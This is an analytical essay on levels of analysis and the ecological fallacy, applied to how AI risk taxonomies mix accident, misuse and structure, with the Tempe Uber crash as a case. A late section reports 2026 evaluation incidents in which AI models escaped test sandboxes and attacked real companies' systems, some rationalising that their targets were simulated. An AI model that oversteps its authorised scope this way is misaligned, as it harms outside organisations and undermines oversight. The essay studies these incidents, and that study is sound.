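People who infer a peaceful world from peaceful pairs reason from the parts to the whole. The reverse error is to take a pattern among groups as evidence about their members. Researchers have called this the ecological fallacy since 1958, according to *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation*. In the best-known demonstration, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson used the 1930 United States census to compare correlations for individuals with those for the areas they lived in. A correlation measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1.

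| | Individuals | 48 states | 9 census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being foreign-born and being illiterate | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
| Being Black and being illiterate | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |

About 10 per cent of foreign-born people aged ten or over were illiterate, compared with 3 per cent of those born in the United States. Yet states with more immigrants had lower illiteracy. Someone with only the state figures might have concluded that immigrants were more likely to be literate than natives. The likely explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where more of the natives could read.

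In the other comparison, the figures for areas show the correct direction of the relationship but greatly exaggerate its strength, more so for the nine large divisions than for the 48 states. A researcher could therefore make the relationship look stronger just by using larger areas.

The reason is simple. Imagine a town of 100 people, of whom 20 are foreign-born and 10 are illiterate. Anywhere from none to all ten of the illiterate people could be foreign-born, and the two percentages would be the same. Robinson worked out what a researcher would need to know to get from one correlation to the other:

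rₑ = k₁r − k₂r_w

Here rₑ is the correlation between areas, r is the correlation for all individuals, and r_w is the average correlation for individuals within the same area. The weights k₁ and k₂ depend on how strongly people with each characteristic cluster in particular areas. The translation is exact, but it is little help to someone who has only the figures for areas, because r_w cannot be calculated from them. Robinson concluded that researchers cannot substitute correlations between areas for correlations between individuals, and acknowledged that this threw serious doubt on a number of important studies.

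Ray makes a similar complaint about system totals. If years with more democracies also had more states at war, this would not show that democracies were warlike, because the extra wars might all have been between autocracies.

Researchers can also be too suspicious of evidence about groups. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises a tendency among epidemiologists to believe that associations between individuals are inherently closer to the truth. Statistical models that include both individuals and areas can now estimate, for instance, how a neighbourhood affects its residents' health. But they require data on individuals, which Robinson's contemporaries often lacked.

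### Totals and systems

Robinson's areas are only collections of people, whereas scholars of international relations usually think of a system as more than a collection. Moul (1973), in *The Level of Analysis Problem Revisited*, warns against treating "system" and "aggregate" as synonyms. Researchers calculate an aggregate from figures for the parts. His example is the number of people killed in wars throughout the international system, which is the sum of each state's deaths. He points out that the studies he examined derived the system's characteristics in this way.

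By this standard, the share of democracies and the share of states at war are both aggregates, so most tests of the democratic peace compare one aggregate with another. Such a test could not explain why the two imaginary worlds with separate regions have very different amounts of war, because they have the same share of democracies. The worlds differ in which democracies have autocratic neighbours, and a researcher cannot learn that by adding up facts about single states.

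This does not mean that a system is made of anything besides its members. Philosophers say that a group's properties supervene on those of individuals, meaning that the group cannot change unless something about the individuals changes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* gives the example of a football club, which cannot turn into a golf club unless its members change some of their beliefs, their relations to each other or something similar. Some philosophers infer that the individuals are the only causes, so explanations that mention the group are dispensable.

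Christian List and Kai Spiekermann argued in 2013 that explanations at the higher level are sometimes needed all the same. They gave three conditions:

1. The system can be described at more than one level.
2. Many different arrangements of individuals could produce the same higher-level property.
3. The relation between the higher-level properties would hold whichever of those arrangements occurred.

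Suppose a rise in unemployment leads to more crime, and would have done so whichever workers had lost their jobs. Even a complete list of the people dismissed would then be a poor explanation of the crime wave, because it would not show that other dismissals would have had the same result.

This test differs from Ray's. In the simple formula, W depends on the share of democracies and not on which states are democratic, so the relation between W and that share meets the third condition. But anyone who knows the war rates for pairs can derive this relation by arithmetic, so by Ray's test the system level would add nothing. Ray was asking whether studying the system reveals something new, while List and Spiekermann were asking which description explains better. A successful translation therefore doesn't make the higher-level explanation redundant.

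If states can fight only their neighbours, the share of democracies no longer meets the third condition, because the same share can produce a war rate of 0.5 or 1.25. A scholar would then need a more specific variable to explain the amount of war, but it could still describe the whole system rather than single states. For example, the proportion of neighbouring pairs that are mixed may predict war much better than the number of democracies does.

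## Whether accident, misuse and structure are levels

Scholars of democracy and war usually know whether a claim is about a pair of states or the whole system. The common terms for AI risks (accident, misuse and structure) are harder to assign to a level. They might belong to different levels or differ in some other way, such as whether anyone intended the harm.

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in February 2019, analysts commonly divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. They thought this left out harms that occur even when a technology works and nobody abuses it. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start a large war. The trains ran as intended. (Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.)

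This example suggests that "structure" does not name a single level. Allison used a very similar fact, that Russia could not mobilise partially, to show how an army's routines limit its government. He placed the cause inside a state, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat it as part of the situation that all the governments faced.

### The counterfactual test

Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate the three perspectives by asking what would have to change to prevent the harm. People who worry about misuse think of changing a malicious person's motives, incentives or access to the technology, while those who worry about accidents think of making an engineer more patient, competent or cautious. In both cases, one agent could make the harm much less likely by behaving differently. On the structural perspective, the risk in many situations would stay about the same whatever any one agent did. Similarly, it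 may be more useful to ask why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche than to ask what set off the snow.

The test is useful, but some risks pass it without having a structural cause. Imagine ten criminals who each have a 10 per cent chance of using an AI system to cause a disaster, independently of each other. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

If the police arrest one of the criminals, the risk falls only from 65 per cent to 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61 per cent. The drop is small only because there are many criminals. Incentives would matter if the crime paid so well that a newcomer replaced anybody the police arrested. The risk would then return to 65 per cent after every arrest.

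Zwetsloot and Dafoe take the word "structure" from social scientists, who contrast it with agency. As Wendt argued against Hollis and Smith, that contrast is not the same as a difference of level. An "agent" can be a person, a company or a state, so the result of the test may depend on which one the analyst means.

### Two directions

The first of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two questions about structure is whether AI could change political, social or economic structures so that even competent, well-meaning people face pressure to take risks. Besides the example of tracking nuclear missiles, they suggest that AI might help cyberattackers more than defenders, which would push governments to break into each other's networks first. AI might also favour big companies and so produce monopolies, or erode privacy by making personal data easier to collect and sell.

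The other question is whether existing structures make AI itself more dangerous. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, said he thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. If such a weapon then malfunctioned, competition between countries would be a cause of the accident. Legislatures, agencies and courts can use regulation and liability to change competitive pressures within a country, but no authority can do this between countries. This lack of authority is the anarchy in Waltz's third image.

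Scholars of international relations use "level" to mean either where a cause is located or what is being explained, and these two questions involve both meanings. When structure affects AI, the cause is located in the structure, and the thing explained can be as small as one car crash. When AI affects structure, the structure is what changes, and sometimes that change is itself the harm, as with a monopoly, which is a condition of a whole market. A reader can't tell from the word "structural" alone which of these the writer means.

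### The crash in Tempe

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of structure affecting AI is a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later showed that the car had detected Herzberg early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress Uber's new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

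At that time the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had published only preliminary findings. Automotive Fleet's *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicles Rely on Humans to Brake in Emergencies* (2018) reports that, according to those findings, Uber disabled the brake to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final findings, in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), support only part of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account.

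The car's perception system did fail. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk. The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

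By a rough calculation, a car moving at speed v and t seconds from an obstacle must slow down at a rate of at least v/(2t) to stop in time, so the delay meant the car had to brake harder.

| Seconds before impact | What happened | Speed | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Sensors first detected Herzberg | 44 mph | 1.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 | Software registered an emergency | 43 mph | 8 m/s² |
| 0.2 | Software finished a one-second wait | 41 mph | 45 m/s² |

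Gentle braking would have been enough at first. By the time the software registered an emergency, the car needed to brake harder than Uber's limit of 7 m/s², though perhaps no harder than the roughly 9 m/s² that police found it could manage on that road. Uber had also programmed the software to wait one second before responding to an emergency, partly because of concerns about false alarms and partly to let the operator take over, but the software did not alert her when the wait began. After the wait, no car could have stopped in time. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

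The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had installed a second emergency brake, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account fits this brake better. In Volvo's simulations, it prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and reduced the speed of impact to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo and Uber said they turned it off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and because the car had no way to choose between two braking commands. The companies solved both problems within nine months of the crash, which suggests that they could have done so earlier but had not made it a priority.

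The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Contributing causes included Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The NTSB did not list pressure from rivals or from the chief executive as a cause.

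### Pressure inside the company and outside it

The evidence for such pressure comes from journalists at Business Insider, who in 2018 interviewed seven current and former employees of Uber's self-driving unit and examined internal documents. Employees said managers wanted to impress the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, with a smooth demonstration ride, and that some staff received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. In November 2017 a member of the product team asked engineers to allow only one "bad experience" per ride in a demonstration planned for the end of the year.

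Two days later, several engineers wrote that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They gave safety as the reason, since a sudden manoeuvre could be dangerous if the operator did not take over and other drivers were not paying attention. But the timing is suggestive, and one employee observed that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. Both motives may have played a part, and the documents do not show which mattered more.

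Uber was certainly behind its rivals. Business Insider also reported that its cars struggled to drive 13 miles between interventions by a backup driver. In California in 2017, Waymo reported more than 5,500 miles per intervention and General Motors more than 1,200. But the claim that this gap led the engineers to disable the brake is an inference.

A better-documented trade-off is Uber's decision in autumn 2017 to put one operator in each test car instead of two. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it run more test cars. The NTSB concluded that the change also removed a layer of safety, since a second operator could have spotted the danger or reminded the first to watch the road.

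### Which category the crash belongs in

The software's failure to recognise Herzberg fits the definition of an accident, because nobody intended it. The one-second wait fits less well, because the system behaved as its engineers had intended. The operator was watching television against company rules, which is arguably misuse, since misuse need not be malicious. If the employees were right about the pressure on engineers, the crash had structural causes too.

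The counterfactual test does not settle the question. An attentive operator would probably have prevented this death. But people are very poor at monitoring a machine that seldom fails. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's infrequent checks found 18 operators who had broken the company's phone rules. A different operator might have been looking at a phone that night, or on another night. One person's behaviour could decide whether this crash happened, but it made much less difference to the risk of such a crash over thousands of trips. Similarly, a reckless leader can explain why one state went to war without explaining why wars were frequent.

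The answer also changes if the agent is Uber. After the crash, the company went back to two operators per car, monitored their attention and stopped suppressing emergency braking. One company could greatly reduce the risk from its own cars. But the NTSB pointed out in 2019 that other developers could still test in Arizona just as Uber had. The risk looks structural when the agent is an operator, much less structural when the agent is Uber and only its own cars are considered, and structural again when the question is about every developer in the state.

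### A category or a perspective

One solution is to stop trying to place each risk under a single heading. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write of a "structural perspective" almost throughout and of "structural risks" only once. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, also thinks structural risk is clearer as a perspective, and cites Sam Clarke of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who framed it that way in 2022. On this view, analysts can look for structural causes behind any risk, including accidents and misuse. Asking what share of AI risk is structural may then make no sense.

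Imagine 100 harms, of which 70 are accidents and 30 are misuses. Structural causes contributed to 60 of them. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | With a structural cause | Without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Misuses | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Suppose that 100 harms consist of 70 accidents and 30 cases of misuse, and that 60 of the 100 also had a structural cause. An analyst who lists accident, misuse and structure side by side will count 70 + 30 + 60 = 160 labels. Structure then has 60 of the 160 labels, or 37.5 per cent, but that figure is meaningless because adding a fourth category would reduce it. The meaningful figure is the 60 per cent of harms that had a structural cause. Accidents and misuse still account for all 100 harms, not just the other 40.

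The analyst can instead ask how many harms a particular change would prevent. Suppose that each of the 45 accidents in the table's first cell required both a software fault and a rushed schedule. Either better software or a slower schedule would prevent all 45. Doing both would still prevent only 45, not the 90 obtained by adding the two benefits.

A taxonomy that treats structure only as a perspective leaves some harms without a category. For example, AI could let one company dominate a market without any accident or misuse. Clarke's framing, as Kilian describes it, separates "AI risks with structural causes" from "non-AI risks partly caused by AI". Many risks of the first kind are also accidents or misuses, but the second kind includes harms that are neither, and these could form a category of their own.

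Suppose there are 20 such harms in addition to the original 100. One analyst could say that a sixth of all harms are structural (20 out of 120), and another that two thirds are (80 out of 120). They would agree on every fact and differ only in what they meant by "structural".

### Krueger's objection

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, also wants to drop the split between accident and misuse. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.) He argues that "a known side-effect is not an accident", and that calling a harm an accident suggests nobody could have foreseen it, which absolves the people who developed or released the technology. He writes that they should have known better and that some of them almost certainly did.

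Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, made the same complaint about the Tempe crash. He wrote that it "was not an accident", because it was predictable and avoidable. (His statement appears in a document headed "Highway Accident Report".)

Several people who replied to Krueger understood the word "accident" differently. John Wentworth thought of industrial accidents, which he associated with obvious risks that nobody had reduced. Rohin Shah mentioned the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing. Shah thought "structural", rather than "accident", suggested that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

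Seb Farquhar suggested that Krueger had in mind harms that people cause through negligence, which would come between accident and misuse. This seems right, and it makes the problem look manageable, because criminal lawyers already grade fault more finely, from purpose through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. A taxonomy could use those grades, though analysts would often have to guess what a developer knew.

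Steven Byrnes defended a distinction between AI that does what its designers wanted and AI that does not. Newcomers often assume that if AI killed everyone, somebody must have wanted it to, so he finds a word for cases where nobody did useful. Rob Bensinger drew a similar line but had to add a rule for borderline cases. If a would-be dictator loses control of an AI system, Bensinger counts the result as an accident because what the person wanted no longer matters.

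Even Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything. He imagined a war in which each side's AI does what its generals want and everyone dies in the crossfire, which he would not call an accident or misuse. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers intended that outcome.

They can both be right, because they are talking about different levels. Each country intended its own attacks, but the two sets of attacks together killed everyone, which neither country intended. An analyst who knew only what each side had asked its system to do would also need to know how the two systems would respond to each other. Singer's translation requires this kind of premise.

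The commenter zeshen thought the labels could still help people choose remedies. With guns, better safety protocols could stop someone from mistaking a real gun for a prop, and better laws and security could prevent school shootings. For guns in wars, the remedy might be better international relations. The first two cases differ in whether the harm is intended, and only the third remedy requires states to change how they treat each other.

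### Kilian's three kinds of structural risk

Kilian keeps the term "structural risk" and divides it by where the chain of causes begins. It can begin with a social condition (an "antecedent structural cause"), as when competition leads a company to release a model before testing it thoroughly, or with the technology (an "antecedent AI system cause"), as when AI makes hidden nuclear weapons easier to find. These two kinds roughly match the two directions of causation in Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

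Kilian adds a third kind, the harmful feedback loop. Companies hurry to release AI systems because their rivals do. Governments then invest more for fear of falling behind, which adds to the pressure on the companies.

Kilian admits that the scheme has something of a "chicken-and-egg problem", because each interaction leads to others. By Kilian's account, mistrust of China led the United States to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and the restrictions created a black market and sped up China's own chip-making. One analyst could begin this story with mistrust between states and another with the chips. The first two kinds therefore differ in what comes first, not in level.

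A feedback loop comes closer to having a level of its own. Suppose that one country raises its spending on military AI by 10 units, and that each country answers any increase by the other with an increase 0.8 times as large. The increases are then 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and they add up to

10/(1 − 0.8) = 50

If each country answered the other's last increase with one 0.9 times as large, the total would be 100 (these figures are also invented). The fivefold growth is a property of the two countries together. Someone who studied either one alone would find a government that always responds with less than its rival's last increase, which sounds like restraint.

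Kilian does use levels, but within structural risk, tracing each of its three drivers (trust, power and incentives) from the micro level of individuals and companies, through organised groups, to the macro level of the whole world. A company that bypasses safety standards because of market pressure is at a lower level than a state that puts AI into its military because it expects a rival to do so. If structural risks can occur at all these levels, structural risk cannot itself be one of them.

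Kilian also wavers between treating structure as a perspective on AI risks and treating it as a category of them. The paper argues that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, but it also calls complex dynamics such as geopolitical races a more pressing challenge to international security than accidents and bad actors. If the races cause many of the accidents, this comparison partly ranks a cause against its own effects.

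### Intent, distance and level

Accident and misuse differ mainly in intent. An engineer who deletes a safety check by mistake is at the same level as one who deletes it as sabotage, and they may do the same damage. Structure differs from both mainly in its distance from the harm. In the Tempe crash, the more distant causes also tended to be at higher levels, which makes distance and level easy to confuse.

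| Possible cause | When it arose | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The operator looked at her phone | 6 seconds before the crash | Person |
| Engineers suppressed hard braking | About 4 months before | Team |
| Uber removed the second operator | About 5 months before | Company |
| Arizona allowed testing without an application | About 2½ years before | Government |
| Uber competed with Waymo and General Motors | Throughout | Market |

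But a higher-level cause can be closer to the harm than a lower-level one. Arizona's policy began with an executive order, so the act of one person, the governor, was further from the crash than the decisions of a company. In the 2010 flash crash, the interaction of many companies' algorithms was the last step before the harm.

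## How published AI risk taxonomies mix levels

The categories in a published taxonomy may refer to different levels, even though accident, misuse and structure are not levels. A reader can check by asking where the cause is in each category and what the category explains. Either answer may involve an AI system, a person, an organisation, a state, or a system of competing actors, such as rival companies or governments.

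### Five taxonomies

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four sources of catastrophe. Malicious use is deliberate harm by individuals or groups. An AI race is competition that pushes companies and states to release unsafe systems or hand control to them. Organisational risks are accidents at the organisations that build and use AI, comparable to the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters. Rogue AIs are systems that people can no longer control.

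The latest International AI Safety Report has three headings: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its systemic risks include effects on the labour market.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published a taxonomy by Puscas in 2023. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) describes its two clusters of risks. One covers risks of the technology itself, which concern safety, cybersecurity and how people interact with machines. The other covers risks to global security, namely miscalculation, escalation and the proliferation of weapons.

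The AI Risk Repository, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects 1,725 risks that Slattery and colleagues drew from earlier taxonomies. Its causal taxonomy codes whether a human or an AI system causes a risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after release. Its domain taxonomy sorts risks by type of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

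The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes "systemic risk" a legal category. Article 3(65) ties it to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' wide reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that could spread at scale.

| Taxonomy | Category | Where the cause is | What the category explains |
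|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Person, organisation or state | Deliberate harm by that actor |
| | AI race | System of competing actors | Unsafe choices by organisations and states, and conditions such as mass unemployment |
| | Organisational risks | Organisation | Accidents at one organisation |
| | Rogue AIs | AI system | Harmful behaviour by an AI system |
| International AI Safety Report | Misuse | Person, organisation or state | Deliberate harm by that actor |
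| | Malfunctions | AI system | Failure of an AI system |
| | Systemic risks | System of competing actors | Conditions of a whole society |
| MIT repository, cause codes | Human | Person, organisation or state | Any harm |
| | AI | AI system | Any harm |
| | Other | An interaction, or unclear | Any harm |
| MIT repository, two of the subdomains | Competitive dynamics | System of competing actors | Release of unsafe systems by organisations and states |
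| | Environmental harm | Any level | Damage to the environment |
| UNIDIR | Risks of the technology | AI system, or a person using it | Failure of an AI system |
| | Risks to global security | State, or system of competing actors | Events between states |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | AI system | Any harm with a wide reach |

Some of these codings are debatable. Malicious use, for example, is hard to assign to a single level, even though it seems to concern single actors. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that when many groups can use a dangerous technology, the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone. How cautious that group is depends partly on how many groups there are, which is a property of the whole set of groups.

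### What the MIT codes leave out

Slattery and colleagues had enough information to code 1,480 of the risks by cause. They attribute 42 per cent to AI systems and 38 per cent to humans, and code the rest, about 300 risks, as "other". The "other" share is 21 per cent in the main text and 20 per cent in a supplementary table.

They acknowledge that many risks come from human decisions and AI behaviour interacting, and that dividing causes between humans and AI simplifies this. They also say that existing taxonomies rarely explained such interactions explicitly. The 300 risks under "other" also include risks whose source was unclear, so they are not a count of interactions. For example, one document warns that the complex software used to build language models "could bring threats", but does not specify who or what would exploit the software. Some of the risks under "human" or "AI" probably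 involve interactions too, since the coders followed the original documents' wording.

The "human" code also combines three levels, since a careless engineer, a negligent company and a hostile government all count as human causes. A race between companies has no code of its own, so a coder would have to label it "human" or "other".

Slattery and colleagues built two taxonomies because they could not fit the frameworks they found into one. Some frameworks described how, when or why a risk arises, while others described particular hazards and harms. Separating cause from effect in this way is close to separating the location of a cause from the thing explained, but the separation is incomplete. The domain taxonomy is meant to classify outcomes, yet it includes competitive dynamics, which it describes as increasing the risk of releasing "unsafe and error-prone systems" and which are therefore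 a cause of other entries on the list, such as systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions.

### Three meanings of "systemic"

The International AI Safety Report and the AI Act use "systemic" to mean different things. In the report, a systemic risk is roughly a harmful change in society that results from the wide use of AI. In the Act, the risk comes from a capable model, and "systemic" describes how far the harm could reach.

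The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models lists four systemic risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (Chin, 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*). If a terrorist used a model to design a pathogen, the risk would count as systemic under the code but as misuse in the International AI Safety Report.

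Both uses are sensible. The Act has to determine which models need extra safeguards, so the size of the possible harm matters more than whether a terrorist or a software fault would cause it. But comparing how much each institution worries about "systemic risks" would mean comparing different things.

Chin uses "systemic risk" in a third sense, for risks with non-linear causes such as feedback loops and cascading failures. Slattery and colleagues warn about this kind of confusion, where one name covers different risks. Their example is "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

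### The security tests of 2026

A series of incidents in the summer of 2026 shows how the two questions apply to real events. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in three incidents, found across 141,006 test runs, Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. In September *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

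These reports raise at least three questions: why a model carried on, why a test was connected to the internet, and why several companies had such incidents.

Anthropic tested models by asking them to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. In its written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, but it treated the company as part of the exercise and continued. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

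In July Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the models act as people intend. In September, after finding a fourth incident from January, Anthropic revised this judgment and blamed recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

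Researchers restarted the models at various points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the environment was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its earlier good behaviour was apparently partly luck. These results are all evidence about AI systems, and they help explain why a model continued an attack.

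The tests were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that builds security tests. The evidence does not explain the connection, whose cause lay in the dealings between the two organisations. The connection would have been open even if the models had been more cautious, and closing it would not have made their reasoning any less biased.

Anthropic's July and September diagnoses are therefore partly answers to different questions, and both could be right, but they conflict on one point. In July Anthropic also wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

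In other tests, models had internet access for different reasons. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The explanation for the access is therefore at the level of the AI system in the first case and at the level of an organisation in the second.

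News reports placed the cause of a single incident at different levels. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the model's internet access to an error by Meta's testing partner. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) says the model "accessed the internet on its own". Both accounts can be true if the partner left a connection open and the model used it without being told to.

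### Why several companies?

Meta's disclosure was the third of its kind in a few weeks, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. The companies' disclosures do not establish that competition caused these incidents, though it may have. Companies in a hurry might check their test environments less carefully, which would make the incidents an example of an AI race. There are also two more mundane explanations.

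One is a shared supplier. The same partner built all four tests in which Anthropic had incidents. Moon (2026) reports in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* that Meta also blamed its evaluation partner. Meta's partner may have been the same company, since the article's web address contains the word "irregular".

A shared supplier can make incidents cluster even if no company is any more careless than before. Suppose that each of five companies has a 10 per cent chance of running tests with an open connection. (The figures are invented.) If the companies' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three of them are affected is

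10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ = 0.9%

If they all use one supplier, which makes the mistake either for all of them or for none, the chance is 10 per cent. The average number of companies affected is 0.5 in both cases. A study of any one company would find a 10 per cent risk either way, so it could not detect the difference.

The other explanation is that companies had started looking for incidents. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure and encouraged other developers to conduct their own. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, and one of Anthropic's incidents dated from January. The summer's cluster was therefore partly a cluster of disclosures, which could have occurred even if the incidents had been spread evenly over the year.

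In Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, the Anthropic incidents could go under rogue AIs because of the models' behaviour, under organisational risks because of the open connection, or under AI race if competition turns out to have contributed. In the International AI Safety Report, they would probably be malfunctions. In the MIT repository, they would count as pre-release risks, which make up only 13 per cent of the coded entries. Pre-release risks that an AI system causes unintentionally make up 2 per cent of entries, and those it causes intentionally make up less than 2 per cent. If a taxonomy allows only one heading per incident, the analyst has to choose between compatible explanations.

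### Do explanations of different things add up?

The case that AI risk taxonomies inherit Singer's problem rests on three premises:

1. Statements that explain different things do not add up.
2. The categories in some taxonomies explain different things.
3. Readers nonetheless compare or add the categories.

The security tests illustrate the first premise. Suppose that 1 per cent of a company's tests have an open connection by mistake, and that a model attacks a real system in 40 per cent of those tests. (These figures are invented too.) Adding the two percentages gives 41, which means nothing. Multiplying them gives

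0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004

so 0.4 per cent of all tests end in an attack. This works only because the 40 per cent refers specifically to tests with an open connection. That detail supplies the translation. An estimate of how often the model misbehaves in general would not be enough, because a model might behave differently when a real network is within reach.

An analyst could reply that nobody adds figures like these. People who compare AI risks usually estimate the chance of a catastrophe from each source, such as 3 per cent from rogue AI and 4 per cent from an AI race. Both figures are then probabilities of a catastrophe, and the only remaining difficulty is that some catastrophes have both sources.

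This is arithmetically right, and it limits how much Singer's argument can show. But the analyst who wrote down 4 per cent for an AI race must have made assumptions about how competition changes companies' behaviour and how often that behaviour ends in disaster, so the estimate still depends on the translation. If the analyst never worked it out, the 4 per cent is a guess about two steps at once, and nobody else can check either.

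### Do the categories explain different things?

A defender of the taxonomies could say that every category explains harm. The categories would then describe causes, at different levels, of one kind of outcome, like Waltz's three images of war, and researchers could put them in one model.

This defence works fairly well for Hendrycks and colleagues, who describe their categories as sources of risk and explain how the sources are connected. In one of their examples, three steps help explain a single attack: an AI race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its systems leaks, and someone with malicious intent obtains it.

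The example does conflict with their description of the four sources as "proximate causes", since a proximate cause is the one nearest to the harm. Here that is the malicious user, and the race is two steps further back. An analyst who took the label literally would classify the attack as malicious use and never attribute it to the race.

The AI race category is also too broad for the defence to hold, because it includes mass unemployment and dependence on AI systems. These are conditions of a society, whereas a terrorist attack is an event, and a theory that explains one may not explain the other.

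UNIDIR's clusters mix levels more clearly, because they include both technical failure, which happens to a machine, and escalation, which happens between states. A false alarm from a faulty warning system could lead to escalation, but whether it does depends on what each government believes about the other and how long it has to decide. The risk of war therefore can't be worked out from the system's failure rate alone.

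The MIT domain taxonomy is an even clearer case, because competitive dynamics and environmental harm are not rival explanations of the same outcome. The AI Act has only one category in the table, so it can't mix levels on its own, but the problem arises when someone compares its "systemic risk" with another source's.

The second premise is therefore true of some taxonomies and only partly true of the best-known one.

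### Do readers compare the categories?

Slattery and colleagues invite a comparison by suggesting that regulators could use training requirements to address the 37 per cent of risks attributed to human decisions, and technical standards to address the 42 per cent attributed to AI systems. (The 37 per cent is presumably the 38 per cent they give elsewhere.) They also recommend using the taxonomies to inform decisions about resources.

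These percentages are shares of the entries in 74 documents. They do not measure how likely the risks are or how much harm they would do. A document that splits privacy into eight entries adds more to the total than one that mentions it once. Three of the documents are closely related papers with the same first author, Weidinger of DeepMind, so some risks may count three times.

Slattery and colleagues note that few entries concern the time before release, and that the right balance would depend on evidence about frequency and severity that their review did not cover. But a regulator who remembered only the two percentages could easily conclude that technical standards deserve slightly more effort than training.

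The percentages also obscure which level to act on. Anthropic's incidents would probably count as AI-caused. Technical standards for models might have helped, but so might a rule requiring companies and their contractors to check every internet connection before a test. An analyst who codes the model as the cause is less likely to think of that rule.

Kilian's comparison of geopolitical races with accidents is another example, since the races cause some of the accidents. Two examples do not show that the habit is common. Settling that question would take a study of how officials and companies use taxonomies, so the third premise has the weakest support.

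### The checklist defence

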